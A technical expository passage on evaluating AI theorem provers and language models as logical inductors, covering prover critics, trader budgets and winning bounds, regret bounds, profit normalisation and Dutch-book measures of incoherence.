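*REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an open prover built on the same pattern. Its critic also trains only on successful searches, and it outputs a probability for each of 32 bins of remaining proof length. These probabilities give the chance that a proof is short if the search finds one. To get the overall chance of finding a short proof, one would have to multiply by the probability that the search finds any proof, which can't be estimated from successful searches alone. *LeanProgress* (2025) likewise predicts the number of steps remaining, and displays it to people choosing a tactic.

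Some critics' outputs are even less like probabilities. In *LEVER* (2026), a language model places each goal in one of seven bins, either by the cost of proving it, from 1.6 to 51.2 cents, or by the length of the proof. The system multiplies its length estimates by 0.2, deliberately underestimating them so that the search explores shorter proofs. A trader could profit from that bias if the estimates were prices, but correcting it might make the search worse. *Compile to Compress* (2026) trains its critic on pairwise comparisons and picks branches by a softmax, a formula that depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave the search unchanged, so no particular score can represent certainty.

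The critic in *Aristotle* learns to tell proven goals from nearby ones that are "disproven or unproven after significant effort". Its training therefore includes failures, but it puts false goals and hard goals in the same class.

### Three claims that separate truth from success

Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026), in *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works*, supply the definitions needed to say what such scores leave out. Let $\mathrm{Prov}(\phi)$ be 1 if $\phi$ has a proof and 0 otherwise, and let $\mathrm{Prov}_B(\phi)$ be 1 if some proof takes at most $B$ calls to the checker. For a particular prover $\pi$, let $V_B^\pi(\phi)$ be the probability, over the prover's own random choices, that it reaches a verified proof within $B$ calls. Then

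$$V_B^\pi(\phi)\;\le\;\mathrm{Prov}_B(\phi)\;\le\;\mathrm{Prov}(\phi).$$

A critic trained on success and failure estimates something like the left-hand quantity. In a logical inductor, the price of any theorem tends to 1, however long its proof is.

For an easy theorem, such as "the sum of two even numbers is even", a competent prover's chance of finding a proof and the probability that the claim is true are both close to 1, so the difference between them hardly matters.

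The sentence "This sentence has no proof shorter than a million characters" is true if "proof" means a proof in the prover's own system and that system is consistent. If a shorter proof existed, the system could refute the sentence by checking that proof, so it would be inconsistent. The sentence is also provable, by checking that no string of fewer than a million characters is a proof of it, but every proof is at least a million characters long. A perfect success critic for a prover that can write 10,000 characters should therefore give the sentence a 0, while a reasoner who follows the argument should give it a probability close to 1.

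The third claim is that the prover's own axioms are consistent. If they are, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that they cannot prove it, so the chance of success is 0 for every $B$ and no estimate of the remaining steps can be correct. If the axioms cannot refute the claim either, its price in a logical inductor over those axioms converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, even though a mathematician who trusts the axioms would call the claim true.

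We can still treat a success critic's outputs as prices, but for the sentence "this prover, run on $\phi$ with this random seed, outputs a valid proof within $B$ steps" rather than for $\phi$ itself. Running the prover settles any such sentence. Its price should be no higher than the price of $\phi$, since $\phi$ is true if it has a valid proof. If a longer run continues a shorter one, the price also should not fall as $B$ grows.

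The critic in *VERITAS* (2026) is part of the prover. It scores partial proofs, and the search drops those it rates infeasible. A low score therefore helps cause the failure it predicts, and a trader who sold shares at that price would profit from the score's effect on the search. The tester can avoid this by recording the estimate before the search starts and keeping it out of the search.

### Choosing the days

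Training checkpoints are one candidate for days. In AlphaProof's main training phase, which took about a million steps, the network learned from newly verified proofs, much as a logical inductor learns from its deductive process. Hubert and colleagues found that the final checkpoint solved about 30% of historical Mathematical Olympiad problems with 300 steps of search, which earlier checkpoints could not match even with far more search. But training stops, so the sequence of checkpoints is finite and usually short. A tester also has to know what each checkpoint trained on, because a high price for a theorem whose proof was in the training data may come from memorization.

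Another option is to keep the weights fixed and increase the amount of computation each day. For example, a language model might be allowed 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each claim on day 5 and 2,000 on day 6. This is closer to how Garrabrant and colleagues originally described a reasoner, as filling in one column of a large spreadsheet with probabilities each day. Having to write the probabilities down separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out with more time.

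Provers can solve more problems with more compute. On its benchmark of past Olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with 2 minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips, and 43.7% with 12 hours. It solved 58.3% with an average of 500 chip-days per problem, but this method also retrains the network on variants of the target problem. *Aristotle* similarly retrains on its own failed attempts. In such systems, additional compute also produces new weights, so the tester has to record both the compute and the weights.

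Days can also stand for problem size. On day $n$, the tester asks about the $n$th claim in a family, such as a claim about the $n$th digit of pi. This gives a long record with little computation, but it includes only one price per claim, $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)$, so it cannot show whether prices drift predictably as the model does more computation. The claims also get harder while the model's computing power may stay the same, whereas the reasoner that Garrabrant and colleagues construct has more computing power each day.

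### A model that never changes its prices

If the checkpoint and the amount of computing are the same every day, each sentence keeps one price forever, and such a market always fails the criterion. The reason given earlier, that no program can price theorems and only theorems at exactly 1, doesn't establish how large the errors are. A stronger fact about arithmetic shows that they can't all be as small as a cent. No computable rule can accept every theorem and reject every refutable sentence, even if it is allowed to accept or reject undecidable sentences arbitrarily.

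To see why, suppose the model is a program $M$ that returns a price for every sentence, and that the theory is Peano arithmetic. Using Gödel's methods, we can construct an arithmetical sentence $\sigma$ that amounts to "$M$ prices this sentence at 50 cents or less". If $M$ does price $\sigma$ at 50 cents or less, we can turn the record of that run into a proof of $\sigma$, so $\sigma$ is a theorem priced at 50 cents or less. If $M$ prices $\sigma$ higher, the record gives a refutation, so $\sigma$ is a refutable sentence priced above 50 cents.

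A trader then buys one share of $\sigma$ every day in the first case, or sells one every day in the second. Like the trader that bought "1+1=2" every day at 50 cents, it risks a limited amount before the deductive process settles $\sigma$ and gains at least 50 cents a day from then on, so it exploits the market. Its orders don't depend on the price, so they are continuous, and a program can compute them quickly. A logical inductor can avoid this exploitation when a sentence like $\sigma$ is about one of its early prices, because it can correct its price for the sentence once the record of the run is available, but a frozen model can't make that correction.

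The same construction works if 50 cents is replaced by any threshold strictly between 0 and 1. There are also infinitely many bad prices, because if there were only finitely many, adding a finite table of corrections to the model would produce the impossible rule.

An actual language model fails for a more mundane reason. The sentence $\sigma$ has to describe the whole program, including billions of weights, so it would not fit in the prompt. The tester therefore needs a default price for sentences that are too long, say 50 cents. A trader can then buy a theorem made by joining "1+1=2" to itself with "and" until it exceeds the prompt limit. If the default is a dollar, the trader can sell a long refutable sentence instead.

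There are two ways to avoid this problem. One is to let the system do more computation each day, since its prices can change even if its weights are fixed. For example, it could run a proof search for $n$ hours on day $n$ and raise a sentence's price to a dollar when it finds a proof. The other is to restrict which claims are traded. One program can settle every claim about the digits of pi, so a frozen rule could in principle price them all correctly, and the argument about $\sigma$ doesn't apply. Letting traders bet only once on each sentence stops them from buying $\sigma$ repeatedly, but it isn't enough on its own if they can bet on any sentence of arithmetic, because $\sigma$ has infinitely many variants.

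### Choosing what counts as proved

A proof checker is the strictest source of proved sentences, but it only checks what someone submits. The theory's standard process finds every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters, but it would settle almost nothing of interest in any feasible time. In practice, the tester runs a prover and records what the checker accepts. A timeout adds nothing to the record, because "proof failure is not the same as mathematical falsity" (*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, 2026). The prover should therefore also try to prove the negation, as AlphaProof does. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on conjectures about integer sequences, notes that a conjecture could still be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case neither it nor its negation has a proof.

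The proved sentence must also be the one the system priced. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, the model settled two conjectures by exploiting missing conditions in the questions. One version allowed a constant to be 0, which made its equation impose no real condition. Some of the Lean proofs also assume geometric facts because Lean's library lacks the theory behind them. Such a proof establishes a conditional statement, so in this market it should pay out only on that conditional. *OEIS Open* lowers the risk by using claims that mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations.

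Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest a community that submits machine-checked proofs to a curated database. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, is close to this. Its dated versions show which theorems were available when, and a tester can keep every theorem that has ever appeared, so the set never shrinks. However, contributors add what they find useful, so a given theorem may never appear. A trader that correctly buys a neglected theorem gains nothing by this measure, because the worlds in which the theorem is false are never ruled out. The library also contains mostly positive results, so a model could do well by pricing every candidate entry at a dollar. Adding claims that the checker has refuted would fix that.

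Later publications cover more of mathematics, but they are the least reliable source. Journals sometimes have to withdraw results, which a deductive process may never do. During its training, *Aristotle* found subtle mistakes in a popular textbook. Dates are also a problem. Published work had already resolved 6 of the 100 conjectures on Khaitan and colleagues' list before the model gave its forecasts, and the list wrongly described 5 of those 6 as open. Open conjectures also settle slowly. After about three weeks of attempts, 75 of the 100 were still open, so bets on their truth would have paid nothing, but bets on whether the model would resolve them within that time could all be settled.

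### Choices that leave something to test

A useful test could use 10,000 claims about the outputs of programs that take between a minute and a day to run, so the tester can obtain every answer. The model's weights and the elicitation stay fixed, while its reasoning allowance doubles each day. A separate computer runs the programs and reveals each answer when its program finishes, whatever price the model has set. One frozen model is certain to fail a test that covers all of arithmetic, and a test on famous open conjectures may leave every bet unsettled.

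Traders in this market can buy a claim at 30 cents on day 3 and sell it at 60 cents on day 4, or hold it until the answer arrives. A fixed set of simple traders may gain little if the model's prices reflect what it can work out each day, but they can profit if the prices drift upwards in a way they can foresee. The test keeps the central idea of logical induction, that prices should move sensibly as a reasoner computes more. Because it covers only finitely many days, it can't establish whether the model is a logical inductor.

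Checkpoints can replace the growing allowance if the tester knows the training data and uses only answers that appeared after each checkpoint. A single frozen price per claim also works if the tester fixes a family of decidable claims and allows one bet on each. That version is a forecasting test, and it cannot detect predictable price changes because the prices never change.

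## Bounded budgets and how much a trader can win

The algorithm behind the existence theorem bounds what each trader can win, although the logical induction criterion doesn't require this. For each trader and each budget, we can compute in advance a dollar amount that the trader will never win from that algorithm's prices. A finite record could in principle show a violation of this bound, so the bound is an obvious candidate for a finite counterpart to the criterion, meaning something computable from finite data that stands in for a property defined in the limit.

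### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues build the algorithm from three parts, called MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

*MarketMaker* takes a single trader and finds prices at which that day's orders earn almost nothing. The trader's strategy is a formula, so MarketMaker can compute the trader's orders at any prices before posting them. Suppose the trader deals only in $\phi$ and orders $3(0.6-p)$ shares at a price of $p$. It buys below 60 cents, sells above 60 cents, and does nothing at 60 cents, so MarketMaker posts a price of 60 cents. If the trader instead orders one share whatever the price, MarketMaker charges a dollar, and the share can never be worth more than it cost.

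With several sentences, the order for one may depend on the prices of the others. The proof uses a rule that raises the price of each sentence the trader wants to buy and lowers the price of each one it wants to sell, without leaving the range from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{fix}(\mathbb{V})(\phi)=\max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ \mathbb{V}(\phi)+T_n[\phi](\mathbb{V}))\big).$$

Here $\mathbb{V}$ is a trial list of prices and $T_n[\phi](\mathbb{V})$ is the trader's order for $\phi$ at those prices. The rule maps a cube of possible prices to itself, and it is continuous because the orders are, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at a dollar and sells only at zero, which gains nothing in any world. The exact prices may be irrational, so the algorithm searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trade of day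 $n$ gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in every world. These daily limits are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the trader's total gain always stays below a dollar.

*Budgeter* takes a trader and a whole number $b$, and trims the orders so that the trader never loses more than $b$ dollars. Each day, in every world not yet ruled out, it compares what the trader has left, counting the budget, with what the new orders would lose. If the loss would exceed what is left in any of these worlds, Budgeter scales down all the new orders by the same factor. If the untrimmed trader had lost a total of $b$ dollars or more by the end of an earlier day, in a world not yet ruled out on that day, the trimmed version stops trading for good.

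Suppose a trader buys a share of "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, and the proof arrives on day 100. With a budget of \$1, it has staked the whole dollar after two purchases and never trades again, even after the proof shows that it was right. With a budget of \$50, it keeps trading, because the most it could lose is \$49.50.

*TradingFirm* combines all the polynomial-time traders into one. It goes through a list that contains each of them at least once, lets trader number $k$ start on day $k$, and includes a version of that trader for every budget $b=1,2,3,\ldots$. If $B^{k,b}_n$ stands for the orders of that version on day $n$, the combined order is

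$$F_n=\sum_{k\ge 1}\sum_{b\ge 1}2^{-k-b}\,B^{k,b}_n.$$

On any given day, only finitely many traders have started and budgets above a certain size don't change their orders, so a program can compute this sum. The algorithm then runs MarketMaker against $F$ each day.

If TradingFirm added up the traders without budgets, one trader's unlimited losses could hide another's unlimited winnings. The total would stay small while somebody was exploiting the market. With budgets, the most that all the versions can lose together, after weighting, is

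$$\sum_{k\ge 1}\sum_{b\ge 1}2^{-k-b}\,b=2,$$

so one version's large winnings have to show up in the total.

### A limit on winnings

Garrabrant and colleagues don't state a limit for each trader, but it follows in one line from two of their lemmas. In every world still open on day $n$, the combined trader has gained less than \$1, and all the versions other than $(k,b)$ have together lost at most \$2. The weighted winnings of version $(k,b)$ are therefore less than \$3:

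$$2^{-k-b}\;\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}B^{k,b}_i\Big)\;\le\;\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}F_i\Big)+2\;<\;3,$$

which gives

$$\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}B^{k,b}_i\Big)\;<\;3\cdot 2^{\,k+b}.$$

If the original trader's orders from day $k$ onwards never bring its losses to $b$ dollars, Budgeter does not change them, so the limit applies to the original trader's winnings from those orders.

With a budget of \$1, trader number 20 can win at most $3\cdot 2^{21}$ dollars, or \$6,291,456. A trader that gains 50 cents a day would need more than 12 million days to win that much. Each day is a step of a computation, not a calendar day, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a task. With a budget of \$50, the limit for trader 20 rises to about $3.5\times 10^{21}$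 dollars.

If a benchmark has 5,000 claims and the trader may buy or sell at most one share of each, the trader can't win more than \$5,000, whatever the prices are. This holds even if all the true claims are priced at zero and all the false ones at a dollar, so staying within the limit is not evidence that the prices are good.

A trader that reinvests its winnings would reach the limit sooner. If it starts with \$1 and doubles its money on every claim, it passes \$6.3 million on the 23rd win. But this matters only if the trader is as early in the list as number 20. If the list orders programs by length, a 100-bit program may have about $2^{100}$ others ahead of it, and it could then double its money roughly $2^{100}$ times before reaching its limit.

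These enormous figures come largely from the weights, which Garrabrant and colleagues chose for convenience. The same argument works with any weights that keep the weighted total of the budgets finite. If we replace $2^{-k}$ with $1/(k(k+1))$, which also sums to 1, the limit becomes $3k(k+1)2^b$, or \$2,520 for trader 20 with a budget of \$1.

With a finite list, we don't need unequal weights. If each of $K$ traders has a budget of \$1 and counts equally, MarketMaker sets prices that keep their combined gain below \$1. The other $K-1$ traders can lose at most $K-1$ dollars, so no single trader wins as much as $K$ dollars. For 500 traders the limit is \$500, which a trader betting against a language model could easily exceed on a benchmark of a few thousand claims. The limit covers only those 500 traders and is a theorem about MarketMaker's prices, so exceeding it would show that the language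 model set prices worse than MarketMaker does.

Other logical inductors don't have to respect any of these limits. Suppose that trader 20 buys one share of "1+1=2" every day and that the deductive process has proved the sentence by day 20. If we take the algorithm's prices but set the price of this sentence to zero for the next 7 million days, the trader wins \$7 million without risking any money. The altered market is still a logical inductor because only finitely many days have changed.

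In a sense, though, every logical inductor is backed by a finite amount of money. For any prices that a budgeted trader $T$ doesn't exploit, we can define a second trader $M$ that places exactly the opposite orders. $M$ loses what $T$ wins in each world. $T$'s winnings have an upper limit, so $M$'s losses do too, and Budgeter leaves $M$'s orders unchanged if $M$'s budget is large enough. The two sets of orders cancel at these prices, so they are also the prices of a market in which $T$ and $M$ trade with each other.

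The argument extends to all polynomial-time traders together if their weights shrink fast enough to keep their total budget and total winnings finite. So any logical inductor has the same prices as a market containing all these traders and one opponent with a finite budget. The opponent only needs to cover losses of \$1 in the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, but it might need to cover \$1 trillion in another logical inductor. A tester who puts a ceiling on winnings is in effect choosing the size of the opponent's budget, which the criterion doesn't specify.

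### Regret bounds

Much smaller limits are available for a related problem, in which a forecaster combines the predictions of several experts and wants to do nearly as well as the best of them. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, studied this problem as a market. Participant $i$ starts with a share $w_i$ of the total wealth and gives the next event a probability of $p_i$. Everyone follows the Kelly rule, which says to bet the fraction of one's wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. Supply and demand then balance at a price equal to the average belief, weighted by wealth:

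$$p=\sum_i w_i p_i.$$

If the event happens, participant $i$'s wealth is multiplied by $p_i/p$; otherwise it is multiplied by $(1-p_i)/(1-p)$. Money therefore moves towards the participants who predict well. In a simulation with 100 participants with fixed beliefs, the market price still followed the observed frequency of the event very closely over 150 rounds.

The accuracy measure here is log loss. A forecaster who gave probability $q$ to what actually happened receives a penalty of $\ln(1/q)$, which is about 0.69 for a probability of 50% and about 0.11 for 90%. Let $L$ be the market's total penalty and $L_i$ that of participant $i$. Multiplying out the changes in wealth, participant $i$ ends with $w_i e^{L-L_i}$. Nobody can own more than all the money, so this is at most 1, and

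$$L\;\le\;L_i+\ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

The difference $L-L_i$ is the market's *regret* with respect to that participant. With 500 equally wealthy participants, the regret can't exceed $\ln 500$, about 6.2, however many claims there are. Over 10,000 claims, the average is at most about 0.0006 per claim, which is a demanding standard. A participant with a weight of $2^{-21}$ can cause at most 14.6 of regret, whereas the same weight in TradingFirm allowed winnings of \$6.3 million.

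Both figures come from a limit on the total amount of money, and they differ mostly because they count it differently. Regret under log loss is the logarithm of the factor by which a participant's wealth has grown. If the market keeps pricing true claims at 50 cents, a Kelly bettor who is certain of them doubles its wealth each time. Starting from a share of $2^{-21}$, it owns all the money after 21 claims, so the market can't misprice a 22nd claim in the same way. The trader that gains 50 cents a day makes the same correct judgement but never raises its stakes, which is why it can keep winning against the algorithm for millions of days.

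A regret bound limits the loss from giving too little weight to an expert who predicts better overall, including one who bets only occasionally. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that an expert who bets a fraction $\lambda$ of the Kelly amount acts like a full Kelly bettor with the belief $\lambda p_i+(1-\lambda)p$. At $\lambda=0$ this belief is the market price, so the expert doesn't bet in that round and adds nothing to the regret. If an expert bets on only 30 claims, however, the whole regret of 6.2 may fall on those 30, an average of 0.21 each, which is roughly the difference between giving the right answer a probability of 81% and giving it 100%.

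The bound also doesn't guarantee better performance than the best expert on the list. If all 500 experts give every claim a probability of 50%, the market does too, and its regret is zero. The bound counts only claims that get an answer, whereas the limit on winnings also covers trades for which no answer ever comes, such as buying a claim today to sell it tomorrow, or buying several undecidable claims of which at least one must be true. But the limit doesn't ensure that a predictable error ends quickly when the traders who have noticed it place small bets.

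Regret can also grow with time when the set of strategies is infinite. *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data* (2026) considers a bettor who can choose any stake in an interval. Regret of order $\ln n$ after $n$ rounds is straightforward to achieve in that game, and the paper studies whether a betting strategy can reduce it to order $\ln\ln n$. Ignoring constant factors, these are 9.2 and 2.2 at 10,000 rounds, so regret can stay small enough to compare with data even for an infinite set of strategies, provided the set has a simple structure.

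### Allowances instead of a fixed budget

Budgets can also work when the outcome depends on what the reasoner does. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) consider an agent that picks one of a set of options in each round and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns the rewards the other options would have given. Hypotheses take the place of traders, and each one gives a recommended option and a promised reward.

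The construction holds an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The highest bidder decides which option the agent takes, pays its bid, and collects the reward. A hypothesis that keeps promising too much runs out of wealth, and the agent stops following it.

A hypothesis that loses all its money can recover, because every hypothesis receives an allowance. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, hypothesis $i$ receives $1/(n i^2)$ in round $n$. Each hypothesis gets an infinite amount in the long run, but the average amount paid out per round tends to zero. Under Budgeter, by contrast, a version of a trader that uses up its budget never trades again, and only the versions with larger budgets and smaller weights remain.

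The agent takes the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. Its estimates can exceed its actual rewards in total by no more than the allowances paid out so far. Over 10,000 rounds of the example, these amount to

$$\sum_{i\ge 1}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\sum_{n=1}^{10{,}000}\frac1n\;\approx\;1.64\times 9.79\;\approx\;16.1,$$

so the agent overestimates by at most 0.0016 per round on average. That is a finite guarantee of a useful size. But the theory also requires the agent to keep testing any hypothesis that goes on promising more than the agent's own estimate, and here the guarantee is as slow as anything in logical induction. Hypothesis 20 receives 1/400 as much as hypothesis 1. If it never won an auction, it would need more than $10^{173}$ rounds to save up enough to make any promise up to 1. The construction limits unjustified optimism early on, while an excellent hypothesis may wait practically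 forever for its turn.

Oesterheld and colleagues don't want to require rational agents to have low regret, and they give an example where low regret conflicts with earning more. Suppose option 1 pays $1/4+p/2$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent chooses option 1, and option 2 always pays $p/4$ more than option 1. An agent that always takes option 1 earns 0.75 a round and has a regret of 0.25, because option 2 would have paid 1. An agent that always takes option 2 has no regret but earns only 0.25 a round. The conflict arises because the rewards depend on the agent's own choice. Similarly, the truth of a sentence about its own price depends on that price, unlike the truth of a claim about a digit of pi. If a theorem prover's search follows its critic's scores, the success that the critic predicts also depends on those scores.

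An agent that satisfies the criterion learns to get good rewards, but its estimates for related claims aren't guaranteed to fit together as a logical inductor's prices do. This coherence matters for logical uncertainty, and Oesterheld and colleagues list as an open question whether a modified criterion could guarantee it.

### What to divide the profit by

A tester who runs budgeted traders against a trained system ends up with an amount of profit, and must divide it by something before comparing it across tests. There are three natural choices. The first is the total amount *staked*, counting the price of every share bought and a dollar minus the price of every share sold. Another is the *capital at risk*, the most that the trader could have lost on any day in any world still open on that day:

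$$C=-\min_{n,\;\mathbb{W}\in\mathcal{PC}(D_n)}\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big).$$

This is the trader's budget as the theory defines it. The tester can also divide by the number of rounds, here the number of claims the system priced.

Suppose a model prices 1,000 claims, one a day. It does well except that once every 20 days it prices a true claim at 10 cents, and a trader recognises these 50 claims and buys one share of each. The trader stakes \$5 in total and gains 90 cents on each share, for a profit of \$45. That is \$9 per dollar staked, but only 4.5 cents per claim priced. If each answer arrives before the next purchase, the trader never has more than 10 cents at risk, so its profit is \$450 per dollar of capital. If all the answers arrive at the end, the trader has \$5 at risk and the figure falls to \$9, even though the model's prices are the same.

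The choice can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model prices all 1,000 claims at 50 cents, 550 of them are true, and a trader buys one share of each. Assume all the answers arrive at the end in both tests.

| | First model: 50 true claims priced at 10 cents | Second model: 1,000 claims priced at 50 cents, 550 true |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | \$45 | \$50 |
| Profit per dollar staked | \$9.00 | \$0.10 |
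| Profit per dollar of capital at risk | \$9.00 | \$0.10 |
| Profit per claim priced | 4.5 cents | 5 cents |

The second model is slightly worse on the measure in the last row, but the first model is 90 times worse on the measures in the two rows above it. Someone who relies on the model for every claim would probably care about the last row, while the other rows are more relevant to someone who worries that an adversary will pick out the model's worst answers.

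Profit per dollar staked has the advantage of staying the same when a trader doubles every order, but it exaggerates errors at low prices. If a model prices a group of claims at 1 cent each and 2% of them are true, a trader that buys them all doubles its money, although the prices are off by only one percentage point. A tester who searches for the trader with the highest return per dollar staked will mostly find cases like this.

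Profit per round is easy to interpret when traders can buy or sell at most one share of each claim, because it is then on the same scale as the average pricing error. Without a limit on orders, it can be useless as a measure of that error. Suppose 1,000 claims behave like tosses of a fair coin and are all correctly priced at 50 cents. A trader stakes \$1 on the first claim being true, doubles its stake after every false claim, and returns to \$1 after every true one. Each true claim wins back everything lost since the previous true claim, plus \$1. If 500 claims are true, including the last, the trader ends \$500 ahead. That is 50 cents per claim, the same as a trader makes from a market that prices every theorem at 50 cents, even though the prices here are correct. After nine false claims in a row, the trader has lost \$511 since its last win and must stake another \$512.

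Measuring capital at risk reveals this strategy, and a budget of \$1 stops it once a run of false claims has used up the dollar and any earlier winnings. Of the three quantities, only capital at risk appears in the definition of exploitation. However, it depends on when the answers arrive, as in the first model. It can also be zero, for instance when logical relations alone guarantee the profit, and the ratio is then undefined.

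None of the three is right for every purpose. It is sensible to fix the budget and the largest order before the test, then publish the profit, total stake, capital at risk and number of claims separately so that readers can calculate the ratios they need. Fixing the budget matters even if nobody divides by it, because it keeps strategies like doubling from reliably making a profit.

### The cost of checking every open world

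Computing the capital at risk exactly is the hard part, because a trader's loss depends on which of its claims are true, and $m$ claims have $2^m$ combinations of truth values. A computer can check the roughly one billion combinations for 30 claims, but not the roughly $2\times 10^{90}$ for 300. The deductive process rules out some combinations, but finding them requires checking whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, and nobody knows a method that does this quickly in every case.

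Ordinary prediction markets often avoid the difficulty because they have a short list of possible outcomes. *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (2025) uses the same kind of budget as Budgeter, under which a trader's loss can't exceed its budget whatever the outcome. In the paper's simulations, the market price converged to the traders' belief for every budget size. The speed was proportional to the budget, so a small budget in such a market delays the correction of a price but doesn't prevent it.

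For a longer list of claims, a tester can treat each claim as if it could be true or false regardless of the others. The worst-case loss is then the sum of the worst-case losses on the separate claims, which takes $m$ steps to compute. This shortcut never understates the loss, because it only adds worlds to those considered, but it can overstate it badly. Suppose a trader buys $\phi$ at 45 cents and "not $\phi$" at 50 cents. Exactly one of the shares will pay a dollar, so the trader is sure to gain 5 cents, but the shortcut counts a possible loss of 95 cents. With a budget of \$1, the trader could make this purchase only once before the claim was settled. The shortcut therefore restricts exactly those traders that check whether the prices of related claims are consistent.

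A compromise is to sort the claims into groups of ten and check all 1,024 combinations within each group, ignoring relations between groups. This gives the tester credit for hedges inside a group and takes modest computation.

The problem disappears if traders hold only one claim at a time. Each trader starts with \$1, stakes no more than it currently has, and waits for the answer before betting again. It then can't lose more than that dollar in any world, and the tester only has to track one number per trader, its wealth. The record of that wealth can also serve as statistical evidence against the prices. But a trader under these rules can't bet on several unsettled claims together, or buy a claim now and sell it after the model has thought for longer. Both kinds of trade help set logical induction apart from ordinary forecasting.

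## Traders who bet only on logical relations

A trader that profits in every possible world can't lose money, so it doesn't need a budget or an answer key. The simplest trader of this kind sees a single list of prices and knows how the claims are logically related. It bets only if some combination of purchases and sales makes money whichever claims are true. For example, suppose a model prices the ten claims that some distant digit of pi is 0, 1, and so on up to 9. The trader doesn't bet if each claim is priced at 10 cents, but if each is priced at 12 cents, it sells one share of every claim for \$1.20 and later pays out \$1, because exactly one of the claims is true.

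"Every possible world" must mean every world that a stated list of relations allows. A trader that could use all of mathematics would know the digit. If it is a 7, that trader would buy the claim that it is a 7 at 10 cents for a sure gain of 90 cents, and only a logically all-knowing model could prevent this. The tester therefore gives the trader only particular relations, such as "exactly one of these ten claims is true". Leaving out a relation can only lower the measured profit, but a wrong relation makes the test refute the wrong thing, as Kato notes in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026).

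### A linear program for the best bet

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, look for the best bet of this kind against a model's forecasts of stock returns. Let $p_i$ be the price of claim $i$, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if claim $i$ is true in world $j$ and 0 if it is false. The trader buys $b_i$ shares of claim $i$, where a negative number means a sale. Its *guaranteed profit* is

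$$G(p)=\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le 1}\;\min_{j}\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

The minimum selects the world in which the bets do worst, and the maximum selects the bets that do best in their worst world. The trader may buy and sell at most one share in total, counting fractions. Without this limit, it could make any sure profit a million times larger by placing the same bets a million times. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) sets no limit, so it treats a Dutch book as a yes-or-no test.

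To compute the guaranteed profit, we can solve a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities:

$$\text{maximise } t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)\ge t \ \text{ for every world } j,\qquad \sum_i|b_i|\le 1.$$

Giving each claim two non-negative variables, one for purchases and one for sales, handles the absolute values. Standard software solves the resulting program quickly unless the list of worlds is very long.

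In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's next daily return would lie between −1 and 0 standard deviations, and 0.3833 that it would lie between 0 and 1. For the whole range from −1 to 1 it gave 0.8167, although the two parts add up to only 0.7833. The best bet is to buy a third of a share of each part and sell a third of a share of the whole range. The trader receives

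$$\frac{0.8167-0.4000-0.3833}{3}\approx 0.0111$$

dollars when it places the bets. If the return falls in the range, exactly one of the two purchases pays a third of a dollar, and the trader owes the same amount on its sale. If the return falls outside the range, nothing pays out. The trader keeps its 1.1 cents either way.

The unit of stake here is one share, whatever its price. The buyer of a share at price $p$ can lose $p$ and the seller can lose $1-p$, so each share puts one dollar at risk between them. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) proposed dividing a sure loss by the size of the bets, measured from the gambler's side, the bookmaker's side or a neutral viewpoint. In the stock example, the trader puts up 32 cents and the other side 68 cents, counting each claim separately. The same sure profit is therefore 3.5 cents per dollar of the trader's money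 and 1.6 cents per dollar of the other side's.

The three statisticians first described such rates in a preprint, *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998). In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019), they suggested using the rates as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics. They were answering a challenge from the statistician Leonard Savage, who wanted a way to represent uncertainty that allows a person to learn just by thinking or computing.

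### Profit as a distance

A list of prices is *coherent* if some probability distribution over the possible worlds assigns each claim a probability equal to its price. De Finetti proved that a list is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it. The guaranteed profit measures how incoherent a list is, since it equals the largest gap between any price and the corresponding price in the nearest coherent list.

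To prove this, we first let the worst case be a probability distribution $\pi$ over worlds instead of a single world. This changes nothing, because an average can't be lower than the smallest of the numbers in it, and a distribution may put all its weight on the worst world. Under $\pi$, claim $i$ has the probability $(M\pi)_i=\sum_j M_{ij}\pi_j$, so

$$G(p)=\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le 1}\;\min_{\pi}\;\sum_i b_i\,\big((M\pi)_i-p_i\big).$$

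The profit is linear in the bets and linear in $\pi$, and both range over closed, bounded and convex sets. The minimax theorem therefore lets us swap the maximum and the minimum. Once $\pi$ is fixed, the trader does best by putting its entire stake on the claim with the largest gap, buying if the price is too low and selling if it is too high. The result is

$$G(p)=\min_{\pi}\;\max_i\;\big|(M\pi)_i-p_i\big|.$$

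In the stock example, raising each part by 1.11 cents and lowering the whole range by 1.11 cents makes the list coherent. No smaller adjustment would work, because the three changes must add up to the shortfall of 3.34 cents.

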